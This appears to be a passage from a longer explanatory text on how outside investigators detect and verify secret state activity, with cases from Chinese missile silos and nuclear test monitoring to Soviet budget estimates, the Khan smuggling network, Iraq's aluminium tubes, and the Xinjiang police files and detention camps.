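US Strategic Command's near-confirmation in 2021 was useful because the command probably had evidence of its own. A Chinese acknowledgement in July 2026 is less useful because it may not refer to the three desert fields. RT (2026), a Russian state outlet summarising a South China Morning Post report, says that an officer in a Chinese television documentary described building positions for missiles. He didn't name the missile, and his description fits the silos that China is also building for the older DF-5, in mountains far from the desert fields.

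### Whether the silos hold missiles

The Washington Post's first report, carried in Anchorage Daily News as *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021), warned that the number of new missiles could be much smaller than the number of silos. In the late 1970s the United States proposed a similar plan, which was to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners would never know which ones to attack. China studied the idea and, according to a history that Lewis and Eveleth quote, dug shallow holes that looked like silos instead. Lewis leaned strongly towards thinking Yumen was another such "shell game", while Eveleth was neutral.

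In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that US intelligence estimates about a third of them hold missiles, which is roughly the same number. Korda (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial images to corroborate this. Six months later, Kristensen and colleagues had searched several kinds of images from several companies and still found no widespread loading.

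How much the lack of images of missiles being loaded counts against the Pentagon's claim depends on how likely a satellite is to photograph a loading. Analysts can recognise the operation, because a satellite photographed what appeared to be one at Jilantai in 2021. But suppose that each loading takes six hours and can start at any time of day, and that satellites take one sufficiently sharp image of each silo a month, always at the same hour. The chance of photographing a given loading is then 6/24 × 1/30, or 1 in 120. If China loaded 100 silos on separate occasions, the chance that satellites missed every loading is (119/120)^100, or about 43%. Finding no images should therefore cut the odds that the Pentagon is right by a little more than half. If the crews worked at night or under cover, it should hardly change the odds. The Pentagon may also have had informants or intercepted messages,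 which don't depend on commercial satellite images.

Covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen in April and May 2024. Kristensen and colleagues judged the covers too low for missile loading, though someone expecting missiles could easily have mistaken them for a sign of it. They think crews were repairing the silo lids, because US intelligence had reported earlier that year that corruption had left some lids unable to open properly.

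Outside estimates of China's whole arsenal also depend on what is in the silos. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has about 620 warheads, but they can match the Pentagon's total of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 to the new silos. Construction has continued around the silo fields, where *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, May 2026) describes launch pads and a network of other military sites. These additions make it more likely that the fields matter to China, but an operational base could still contain many empty silos.

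It is also unclear whether China minded being seen. Some analysts quoted by Good Authority suspected that it wanted the fields found, since a shell game works only if the other side sees the shells. Because satellites follow predictable orbits, a government can time its activity to avoid them, as India did before its 1998 nuclear tests, or to be seen. Puccioni and Ashdown, in *Growth of commercial satellite imagery analysis raises ethical challenges*, note that North Korea launched a space rocket in April 2009 during the few minutes when one of the only high-resolution commercial satellites was passing over. They also describe how publication can destroy a trace. In 2013, North Korea tried to hide a cooling line at its plutonium-producing reactor after news reports that the line was discharging liquid, which showed that the reactor was running.

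### The fire at Natanz

Analysts can sometimes identify a building within hours if someone has already worked out its purpose. On 2 July 2020 Iran's atomic energy agency said an incident had damaged an "industrial shed" under construction at the Natanz enrichment site, and released a photograph of a scorched brick building. Thermal data from an American satellite showed a fire in the north-west corner of the complex at about 2 a.m. that day. Fabian Hinz, then at the Middlebury Institute, and David Albright compared the photograph with satellite images and told the Associated Press that the building was a new workshop for assembling centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Three days later the atomic energy agency's spokesman confirmed that it was meant for advanced centrifuges.

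The thermal data gave the time and rough location, the photograph showed what the building looked like from the ground, and the older satellite images connected it with the workshop. None of them showed what had started the fire. Iran later blamed sabotage, but a gas explosion and a bomb can leave damage that looks similar from orbit, so identifying a culprit required other kinds of evidence.

That September the head of Iran's nuclear agency announced that the country was building a replacement, this time underground. Benito describes how Lewis and his colleagues watched the area around Natanz in Planet's daily images until they saw early signs of construction, then ordered a sharp image of the site. They knew from the announcement what to look for and roughly when, which made their search far easier than Eveleth's.

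### Hearing and sampling a nuclear test

Satellites are less useful for detecting a nuclear test inside a mountain. But the explosion shakes the ground and may leak radioactive gas, and both the seismic waves and the gas can travel far beyond the country's borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for a worldwide network of 170 seismic stations and 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive substances. The treaty has never entered into force, but most of the network is running.

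Seismologists first have to rule out an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement to reach each station is a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. Earthquakes also tend to make stronger surface waves than explosions that send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, and many happen deeper than anyone can drill. Seismologists work out the location from when the waves reach different stations.

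On 3 September 2017 the network recorded an explosion at North Korea's test site with a magnitude of 6.1, measured from waves that had passed through the Earth. To turn magnitude into yield, meaning the energy released in kilotons of TNT, seismologists use formulas fitted to past tests of known size. John Murphy's widely used formula for tests in hard, stable rock is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

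Rearranging it gives log₁₀(yield) = (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.2, so the yield is 10^2.2, or about 158 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The uncertainty is large because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude changes the yield by a factor of 10^(0.2 ÷ 0.75), or about 1.85, so a magnitude of 6.1 ± 0.2 corresponds to a yield between 86 and 293 kilotons. The US Geological Survey's figure was 6.3, at the top of that range. The type of rock matters even more. Murphy's formula for the American test site in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the energy, is magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield), which gives about 490 kilotons for the same magnitude of 6.1. The hard-rock formula suits the North Korean site better, but nobody outside the country has a test of known yield there to check it against. A bomb buried unusually deep also produces a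 smaller magnitude than the formula gives for its yield.

Satellite radar provided a partial check. Teng Wang and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that radar images from before and after the test showed the mountain's surface had moved sideways by up to 3.5 metres. They used this movement to help estimate the bomb's depth and, with seismic modelling, estimated a yield of 120 to 304 kilotons, a range that includes the simple formula's answer. Even 120 kilotons is several times the yield of North Korea's earlier tests, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the main conclusion, though yield alone can't show how the bomb worked.

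Seismic waves also can't prove that a smaller explosion was nuclear, because miners and armies set off large amounts of ordinary explosive. Detecting radioactive xenon can provide that proof. Splitting uranium or plutonium atoms produces several forms of this gas, which hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through cracks in the rock. The forms decay at different rates, so their proportions show roughly when the atoms split. In April 2013 a station at Takasaki in Japan detected two forms in proportions that fitted North Korea's test 55 days earlier. But reactors and factories that make medical isotopes release xenon too, and a well-sealed tunnel may leak none until the gas has mostly decayed. After the 2017 test South Korea detected traces of xenon-133 but could not determine the type of bomb from them.

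Small explosions are much harder to judge. In February 2026 an American official accused China of carrying out a nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China called the accusation groundless. The test-ban organisation confirmed that its stations had recorded two small seismic events near the site that day, but said it could not assess their cause with confidence. Kristensen and colleagues explain that the events were far smaller than a 500-ton explosion, the smallest that the network is meant to identify. Such an explosion would have a magnitude of 4.2 according to Murphy's formula for hard rock. NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring institute, said its data did not rule out a small natural earthquake.

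Satellite images show at least one new tunnel at Lop Nur, along with drill rigs and about a dozen new buildings near the airfield. They make a test there more plausible than at a disused site. But China would need much of the same construction for experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, which the treaty permits. The images therefore add little evidence that a nuclear test took place on that day.

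### Tracing a banned gas to eastern China

Atmospheric scientists have also detected an activity that nobody was looking for. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop producing the gas by 2010, and governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues measured the gas CFC-11 at remote stations around the world. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys about 2% of it each year, and old foam and refrigerators leak some more into the air. Scientists can therefore estimate emissions by comparing the expected destruction with the actual fall in concentration. If the concentration falls more slowly than expected, someone is adding gas. In 2018 Montzka's group reported in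 *Nature* that the concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012 and then fell about half as fast. They estimated that yearly emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

A change in the winds that carry the gas up to where sunlight destroys it could also slow the fall. The group's more detailed models suggested that this might account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions, but could not easily account for all of it. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, air with extra CFC-11 had also begun to arrive together with other industrial chemicals. The group suspected eastern Asia but could not locate the source more precisely, because air mixes before it reaches a remote station.

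Matthew Rigby and colleagues, also writing in *Nature*, narrowed it down in 2019 using two stations much closer to the source, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both stations measure the air many times a day. When the wind blows from a place that emits the gas, the concentration rises above its usual level for a few hours or days. For each measurement, the researchers ran a weather model backwards to work out where the air had been and how much a given emission from each part of the map would have added to the reading. They then searched for the map of emissions that best fitted all the readings. Thousands of readings under different winds leave far fewer possible sources than a single spike, which could have come from many places along the wind's path.

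The researchers estimated that eastern China emitted about 6,400 tonnes a year between 2008 and 2012 and 13,400 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2017. The increase of 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei and explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The researchers found no significant increase from other countries within range of the available stations, but much of the world, including western China, was out of range. The rest of the rise could have come from the unobserved regions.

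Gas measurements could trace the emissions to a region but not to a factory. Reporters and campaigners had already looked for the source by the time Rigby's results appeared. In the summer of 2018, reporters from The New York Times visited Xingfu, an industrial town in Shandong, where a factory owner and others told them that foam makers were still using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, talked to foam companies and reported that 18 of them, in ten provinces, admitted using it. People in a trade may exaggerate what their competitors do, but most of these people were describing their own firms, and their accounts agreed with the gas measurements, which were a different kind of evidence.

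The Chinese government then began inspecting foam factories and looking for illegal producers. Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported in 2021 that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year by 2019. The drop strengthened the case that the extra gas had come from new production, because leaks from old foam in walls and refrigerators would have continued despite the inspections.

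## Following budgets, purchases and supply chains

The foam makers in Shandong had to buy CFC-11 from someone, and a government that digs missile silos has to pay for the concrete. Investigators can look for the spending in budgets and the goods in trade records.

### Gaps in a published budget

If a government publishes a total and most of its parts, an outsider can subtract the parts and ask what the remainder paid for. William Lee, a former CIA employee, used this method on the Soviet Union. He took the output of its machine-building industry, subtracted what went to civilian users and stocks, and treated the rest as weapons. According to *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence* (Harrison, 2003), a 1937 document in the Soviet archives shows that officials already understood the danger of publishing figures that would allow this calculation.

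The method's weakness is that a small percentage error in a large number becomes a large percentage error in the remainder. Suppose an industry produces goods worth 100 billion roubles and civilians take 80 billion, which leaves 20 billion for weapons. If the civilian figure is wrong by 5%, or 4 billion, the weapons figure is wrong by 20%.

The Soviet defence budget revealed little about actual military spending. In the 1970s and early 1980s it stayed between 17 and 18 billion roubles, although the economy was growing. Iurii Masliukov, a former head of the state planning agency, and a colleague later explained that the government had moved weapons purchases and military research to budget lines for developing the national economy, so the "defence" item covered mainly the armed forces' running costs. In March 1989 the defence minister still said that the military received 3% of national output.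 *The Embattled Soviet Economy*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that Mikhail Gorbachev admitted to 9% two months later.

From 2007 the United States published an accurate annual total for its national intelligence programme but not how much each agency received. In August 2013 Barton Gellman and Greg Miller of The Washington Post reported the breakdown from a secret budget summary that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had given the newspaper. The request for that year was $52.6 billion, including $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and $10.3 billion for the office that runs spy satellites.

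The CIA's share was far larger than outsiders had estimated. Almost their only evidence was a figure of $3.1 billion that a congressional subcommittee had accidentally published in 1994. Adjusting that figure for inflation would have given about $4.8 billion, a third of the real amount. An accurate total sets a maximum for each part, but outsiders can learn little from it about how the parts have changed.

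### Costing the Soviet forces piece by piece

The CIA ignored the published Soviet defence budget and built its own estimate item by item. Its analysts estimated how many tanks, aircraft, ships and soldiers the Soviet Union had or bought each year. They multiplied each quantity by what the item would have cost in the United States and added up the results. This gave a dollar figure for comparing the two countries' military efforts. To find out what the forces cost the Soviet economy, they also calculated the total in roubles, using Soviet prices where they knew them and converting the remaining dollar costs with estimated ratios of roubles to dollars.

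In May 1976 the CIA announced that its rouble estimates of Soviet military spending had been much too low. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, gives the new estimate for 1975 as 55 to 60 billion roubles, compared with 34 billion a year earlier. The CIA also raised its estimate of the military's share of national output to between 11% and 13%. The earlier estimate had been about 6%, with 8% as the upper limit, according to Business Week's *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977).

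About 90% of the increase in the CIA's estimate came from a new understanding of Soviet prices and costs, rather than from the discovery of more forces. Suppose analysts count 1,000 tanks that would cost $500,000 each to build in America, or $500 million in all. If they think a Soviet factory spends 0.4 roubles to produce a dollar's worth of tank, they estimate that the tanks cost 200 million roubles. If they then learn that it spends 0.8 roubles, their estimate doubles to 400 million. There are still 1,000 tanks, and they are no better in battle. But Soviet arms factories are less efficient than the analysts thought, so the country is giving up twice as much as they thought to have the same tanks.

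Critics doubted that prices were the CIA's only error. Business Week reported that the estimate for weapons and military construction had roughly quadrupled, so if prices alone were wrong, the Soviet arms industry had to be a quarter as efficient as the CIA had believed. Lee thought the agency had counted the weapons correctly but underestimated their quality. For example, Soviet armoured vehicles had carried costly protection against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for years before the CIA learned of it from vehicles Israel captured in 1973.

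Comparing the rouble and dollar estimates can separate these explanations. A mistake about Soviet prices changes only the rouble figure, while a mistake about the number or quality of weapons changes the dollar figure too. The CIA said its dollar estimates had hardly moved, which supports its account, although outsiders could not check the prices behind them.

The correction also came from outside the method. Business Week traced the revision to secret Soviet documents obtained by two American analysts, one at the CIA and one at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The documents put spending in 1970 at about twice the CIA's figure. The CIA maintained that it would have raised its estimate anyway because it was already updating its prices.

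The CIA's next large error was in the other direction, overstating the growth of Soviet military spending. Noren, who defended the CIA's estimates overall, writes that the agency "missed the boat" in the late 1970s. Soviet weapons purchases had levelled off after 1975, but the CIA kept reporting that military spending was rising by 4% to 5% a year, and announced the change only in 1983.

Estimates for 1980, which Harrison collected, still varied enormously.

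| Source of the estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet budget as published at the time | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget on the basis adopted in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Dmitri Steinberg, an independent scholar | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| DIA, high estimate | 107 | 17.3% |

The later Soviet figure probably left out some military costs, so it is weak evidence that the CIA had overcorrected. Scholars writing for the Stockholm institute later examined large unexplained funds in the Soviet budget and estimated military spending at 10% to 15% of output, according to the newspaper story *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*. Harrison also discusses a photocopied secret report, dated January 1981, with much higher figures than any in the table, but he cannot establish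 where the photocopy came from. All these methods showed that the published budget was false, but none gave a reliable figure to replace it.

### Night lights and official growth figures

Analysts can also test an official figure against something the government does not report. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, used satellite measurements of light at night. Places usually get brighter as they get richer, and a whole country's lights are much harder to fake than a number in a statistical yearbook.

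The study covers 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. For each one, Martinez compared changes in average brightness with changes in reported gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. The key quantity is an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in reported GDP ÷ percentage change in night light

If governments report equally honestly, and light follows output in the same way everywhere, the same percentage increase in light should come with the same reported growth no matter how free a country is. Martinez found that it came with more reported growth in autocracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates* gives the example of a true rate of 2% that becomes 2.7% in the official figures. After 20 years at those rates, the economy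 would look about 15% larger than it was.

The result could be misleading, because light may not follow output in the same way everywhere. An autocracy might grow through industries that use little outdoor lighting, or might already have electrified its villages. In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (2017), Martinez reports that neither these differences nor those in urbanisation and statistical capacity explain the result. Unmeasured differences could still explain it. The satellites of that period also could not detect further brightening in city centres that were already very bright, so growth concentrated in a capital could look like exaggeration.

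The timing is better evidence of manipulation. The gap is larger when growth is low, before elections, and after a country becomes too rich to qualify for foreign aid and so loses a reason to look poor. Martinez also told the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* that the excess growth appears in government consumption and public investment, which outsiders cannot easily check, but not in foreign trade, which they can. Street lighting is unlikely to explain that pattern.

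The 35% is an average, so it does not show that any particular government is lying. The relationship between light and GDP varies widely between countries, and estimates of manipulation are considerably lower when they allow for this.

### Goods, ships and mirror statistics

National totals are too coarse to reveal one secret factory, so investigators look at what the factory would have to buy. The most useful purchases to track are choke-point goods, which the activity needs but few companies make and few other customers want. For a centrifuge plant, these include very strong steels, certain magnets and the devices that control high-speed motors. Advanced AI chips are also choke-point goods. Many governments require a licence to export such goods, so an attempt to buy them can leave a record even if the seller refuses. A careful buyer therefore orders parts just below the controlled specification,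 or raw materials that it can finish elsewhere.

Ulrich and colleagues list the growth in commercial transaction data among the main changes in how outsiders can monitor weapons programmes. Shipping documents name a sender, a receiver and a cargo, and most large ships broadcast their position by radio. But the sender writes the cargo description and could misstate it, and the named receiver may be a trading company rather than the factory that will use the goods.

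Mirror statistics let an investigator check trade records without relying on one party's honesty. The investigator compares one country's recorded exports to a partner with the partner's recorded imports from it. The figures rarely match exactly, because importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and the two customs services may classify the same machine differently. A sudden, large gap in one type of goods is harder to explain in these ways.

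In May 2023 the Financial Times made this comparison for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The European Union had recorded about $2 billion of controlled exports to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, but only about half appeared to have arrived. Russia was the most likely destination for the rest, because it was under sanctions for invading Ukraine and all three countries trade heavily with it, but the statistics could not confirm where the goods went.

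### The Khan network and the BBC China

A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, used the suppliers he had found for that work to sell the technology to other countries. Libya ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, for which Khan had to buy or make about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*. The network divided this work so that no supplier needed to see much of it. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said parts were designed in one country, made in another and shipped from a third, as quoted in Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*.

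One of the workshops was SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company with about 30 permanent staff. A report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) describes how B. S. A. Tahir, a Dubai-based businessman, brought the company an order that its staff believed was for the oil and gas industry. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had placed there, took back each drawing when the part was finished and said he was protecting trade secrets. The factory made 14 types of part and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003.

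Little in this would have alarmed an outsider. The police said that SCOPE had bought 300 tonnes of ordinary grades of aluminium that needed no export licence. But a June 2002 invoice in the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* also lists tubes for centrifuge rotors, made of a stronger alloy that was on a nuclear control list. Even the finished parts were hard to recognise. When the police showed photographs of them to Malaysian nuclear experts, the experts said the parts could belong to many industrial or household devices.

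The quantities were more informative than the shapes. The police list of seized parts includes 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and "crash rings". The matching counts suggest the parts were meant for 2,208 copies of one machine, and few oil companies would want that many. An investigator would need the whole cargo list to see this.

According to accounts by American officials that OODA Loop summarises, the CIA found the cargo by penetrating the factory, not by searching trade records, and satellites then tracked the shipment to Dubai. There the network relabelled it "used machinery" and loaded it onto the BBC China, a German-owned ship. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that American and British officials told the German government about the shipment, the shipping company was contacted, and a US Navy vessel escorted the ship to port. On 4 October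 2003 the authorities in Taranto, Italy, removed five containers.

Even with an informant and a ship in port, they missed a further container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004, according to an inspectors' report obtained by the Guardian and described in the Mail & Guardian. By then Libya had renounced its weapons programme and admitted inspectors, so there was no longer any doubt about what the parts were for.

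The seizure helped investigators find other suppliers. It led to a raid near Johannesburg in September 2004, where police found a system built to run 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. The money was harder to follow. Tahir told the Malaysian police that Iran had paid for an earlier delivery with about $3 million in cash, brought in two briefcases. A bank transfer or even a cryptocurrency payment would have left more evidence for an outsider to find.

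### Tracing parts in a weapon

Investigators can also start with a finished product, such as a weapon, and work backwards. Many electronic parts carry the maker's name, a part number, and a code for the date or batch. Some also have a serial number, which identifies a single item. Investigators ask the manufacturer who bought the part, then ask that buyer the same question, and continue until someone doesn't know or won't answer. This needs the help of companies along the chain, but not of the government that built the weapon.

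Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examined a ballistic missile that struck the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. The design of the remains and a Korean character on one part pointed to North Korea. That February, the organisation reported finding more than 290 foreign electronic components in the remains. About three quarters were linked to companies based in the United States, and most of the readable date codes were from 2021 to 2023.

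A missile cannot be older than its newest original part, so the date codes on its parts show the earliest it could have been built. The codes showed that North Korea had assembled this missile no earlier than March 2023, so Russia fired it less than ten months after assembly. They also showed that North Korea was still getting recent foreign electronics after more than 15 years of UN sanctions.

The brand names on the parts did not show that any American company had sold parts to North Korea. A manufacturer may sell a batch of cheap chips to several distributors, who resell them without recording each one, and some chips are counterfeits with copied markings. A brand name is therefore only weak evidence of who supplied a weapon. Several parts traced to the same small distributor are much stronger evidence.

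### Iraq's aluminium tubes

The best-known failure of this kind of analysis began in March 2001, when American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. The authorities seized a shipment abroad, so analysts could measure the tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the American agencies, called Iraq's pursuit of the tubes "compelling evidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

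Every agency agreed that a centrifuge builder could use the tubes. But because the purchase was dual-use, analysts should have asked whether the innocent use explained the specification as well as the suspicious one did. The innocent use, in artillery rockets, explained it better. Iraq already had an 81-millimetre rocket, the Nasser 81, with a body of the same alloy. After the war, the WMD Commission's *Case Study* found that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those Iraq had used in the rocket in 1996. Iraq had declared that use to international inspectors.

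A rough calculation shows how much this should have mattered. Suppose a rocket programme had a 90% chance of ordering tubes with these dimensions and this alloy, while a centrifuge programme, which could choose among many designs, had a 5% chance. The likelihood ratio for centrifuges is then 5 ÷ 90, or 1 to 18. Someone who began 80% sure that the tubes were for centrifuges should have ended about 18% sure.

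The tubes were also a poor choice for enriching uranium. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that centrifuges with tubes of that diameter could enrich uranium, but Iraq's own prototype from before the 1991 Gulf War had been four or five times as productive. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to make material for one bomb a year, but it was trying to buy enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 machines. The Department of Energy, which had the US government's main centrifuge experts, pointed out that no country seeking the bomb had ever run that many centrifuges, whereas an army can easily use that many rockets.

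Other supposed signs of a nuclear purpose were also weak. The estimate cited a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27. The army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, thought the walls were too thick for a rocket. Its opinion looked like independent support and made the CIA more confident, but its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, which the Department of Energy had published within the government in August 2001.

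The strongest evidence for the CIA's view was that Iraq wanted the tubes made more precisely than its earlier rockets had needed. But the tolerances were looser than those Iraq had used for centrifuges, and a centrifuge builder would have had to alter the tubes so much that the precision would have been wasted. The Department of Energy suggested that inexperienced engineers often demand too much accuracy when they copy someone else's design. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, heard that engineers had tightened the specifications hoping to make the rockets more accurate, and sometimes to look effective to their superiors.

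Iraq's secrecy seemed suspicious as well. According to a passage defending the CIA, reprinted by National Review, an Iraqi agent claimed the tubes were for racing cars in Lebanon, and UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying them for any purpose. Iraq therefore had the same reason to lie whether it wanted the tubes for rockets or for centrifuges, so the lie did little to show which it was. When Iraq did say that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Analysts counted the statement in favour of centrifuges, but it should hardly have changed their estimate, because Iraq would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

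The agencies then settled the matter by something close to a vote. About ten of them had one vote each, and the CIA won a majority over the objections of the Energy and State Departments, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes the Energy Department's analysts as effectively shut out. Those analysts rejected the tubes as evidence but still wrongly agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, partly because it was also trying to buy magnets and balancing machines, which have civilian uses too.

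The mistake was avoidable before the war. In March 2003 ElBaradei reported that inspectors had no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets, and a Senate committee later concluded that the information available to the agencies had also indicated rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The Iraq Survey Group found no centrifuge programme after 1991. Some analysts knew that Iraq had probably copied its rocket from the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's exact specifications to compare with the tubes. The CIA turned the request down in early September 2002, a month before the estimate, because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

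## Using leaks, insiders and incidental records

Purchase records showed which tubes Iraq wanted but not why. The people who ordered the tubes knew why, and outsiders can sometimes learn such things from leaked or stolen documents, or from former insiders who are willing to talk. They can also use incidental records, which are kept for another purpose but happen to reveal the activity, such as an airport's log of landings.

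A leaked file is an internal record, but it serves as an external trace for an investigator who has no inside access. The reporters who published the secret US intelligence budget in 2013, for example, could not search government computers for a missing page. An auditor can choose which records to see and compare copies with the originals, while someone who receives a leak sees only what another person was able and willing to take. The recipient has to work out whether the file is genuine, what is missing and why that person handed it over.

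### Checking whether a leak is genuine

From 2017 the Chinese government detained large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang, in north-west China, in what it calls vocational training centres. A hacker later broke into police computers in two Xinjiang counties and gave tens of thousands of files to Adrian Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington. *The Xinjiang Police Files* (Zenz, 2022) explains how he checked them.

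Zenz first checked whether the files agreed with one another in ways that would be laborious to fake. They included 5,074 photographs of people in police stations or detention centres, each with a file name containing an identity number and a time. When he played the pictures in order, those taken at about the same time showed the same marks on the wall behind the people. Chinese identity numbers encode a person's date of birth and sex, so he could also compare the numbers with the faces. A few numbers were plainly wrong, such as a young child with an older adult's number, but Zenz had often seen such errors in real local records, so a few of them were no reason to suspect a forgery.

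The next check is metadata, the information that a computer or camera stores with a file, such as its creation date. Metadata is easy to edit, so it is more useful for exposing careless forgeries than for proving that a file is real. The photographs of detainees had no camera data, so Zenz could only compare the times in their file names with separate police spreadsheets. He found few serious mismatches.

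A leak is more credible if it contains correct details that were not public at the time. Zenz notes in ChinaFile that one of the most important files, a 2018 speech by the minister of public security, has the same key phrases as a summary on a local government website, but a forger could have copied them from there. The identity numbers are better evidence. Zenz found 209 of the photographed people in other data, and 195 of them were in internal files he had collected in 2019 from social media groups used by local officials, files a forger would have had trouble getting. The other 14 were on government web pages or in databases that had been open online.

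Finally, someone else should confirm a sample, preferably one that the leaker did not choose. Zenz shared the files with more than a dozen news organisations, including ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, and reporters themselves matched pictures of the buildings with satellite images. If publishing the originals would endanger a source, an independent expert can examine them privately, as happened with an earlier leak of Communist Party speeches. That expert writes in RUSI's *Peering into China's Decision-Making* that he would have refused to review the analysis without seeing the originals.

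Zenz acknowledges that someone could plant false files to discredit research on Xinjiang, but argues that only the Chinese government could have produced so much material. That argument was good in 2022 but is weaker now that software can generate convincing pictures and documents in bulk. It also applies only to the collection as a whole. Anyone who handled the files could have added one false document to thousands of real ones, so a document as important as the minister's speech needs its own checks.

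### The detention camps in Xinjiang

By the time the police files appeared, researchers had been studying the camps from outside for four years. They started with government paperwork, including tenders published by local authorities for walls, watchtowers, surveillance systems and police stations inside the compounds. A tender can show what a building is for, which is hard to tell from above, but it doesn't prove that anyone built it. Spending records helped show whether the work went ahead. Batke's *Where did the one million figure for detentions in Xinjiang’s camps come from?* cites an Agence France-Presse estimate that the justice bureaus responsible for the camps spent 577% more in 2017 than they had budgeted. One county's vocational education bureau ordered 194,000 Chinese language practice books in a single month.

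A commercial map then helped researchers find the sites. BuzzFeed News' *Blanked-Out Spots on China's Maps Helped Us Uncover Xinjiang's Camps* (2020) describes how reporters noticed plain grey squares over a known camp on Baidu Maps, a Chinese service. The squares appeared at one zoom level and disappeared at the next, so they were not a loading fault. The reporters checked six known camps and found the squares at five. The sixth may have had none because it had reportedly closed, or because Baidu didn't use the squares in city centres, as the reporters later learned.

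That test showed how often a camp had a blank square, but it didn't measure the chance that a given blank square contained a camp. Xinjiang had 5 million blank squares, and they also covered military bases, power plants, mines and some factories. The reporters reasoned that a camp needs roads, staff, water and electricity, so they searched only near towns and major roads, which cut the list to about 50,000 places. They identified 428 sites that looked like prisons or detention centres. Even if all 428 were on that list, fewer than 1% of the places were detention sites. The squares were therefore a poor signature, but they helped the reporters decide where to look.

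Investigators identified the camps mainly from satellite images, which showed perimeter walls, watchtowers and fenced yards. Older images showed when these had appeared. Images also showed some camps closing, as fences came down and parked cars appeared, often just as a larger and more secure compound opened nearby. In OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office counted 40 buildings in 2018 and 92 in 2020 at one detention centre in Dabancheng, near the regional capital. But images can't show how many people are inside. Experts who studied a Dabancheng site for the BBC estimated that it could hold from 11,000 people in single rooms to 130,000 in dormitories.

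The police files contained names, faces, reasons for detention and the guards' orders. They show that at least 12% of ethnic minority adults in Konasheher county were in a camp, detention centre or prison in 2017 and 2018. In one internal speech, Xinjiang's party secretary told police to shoot dead anyone who tried to escape, an order that no satellite image or tender could have revealed.

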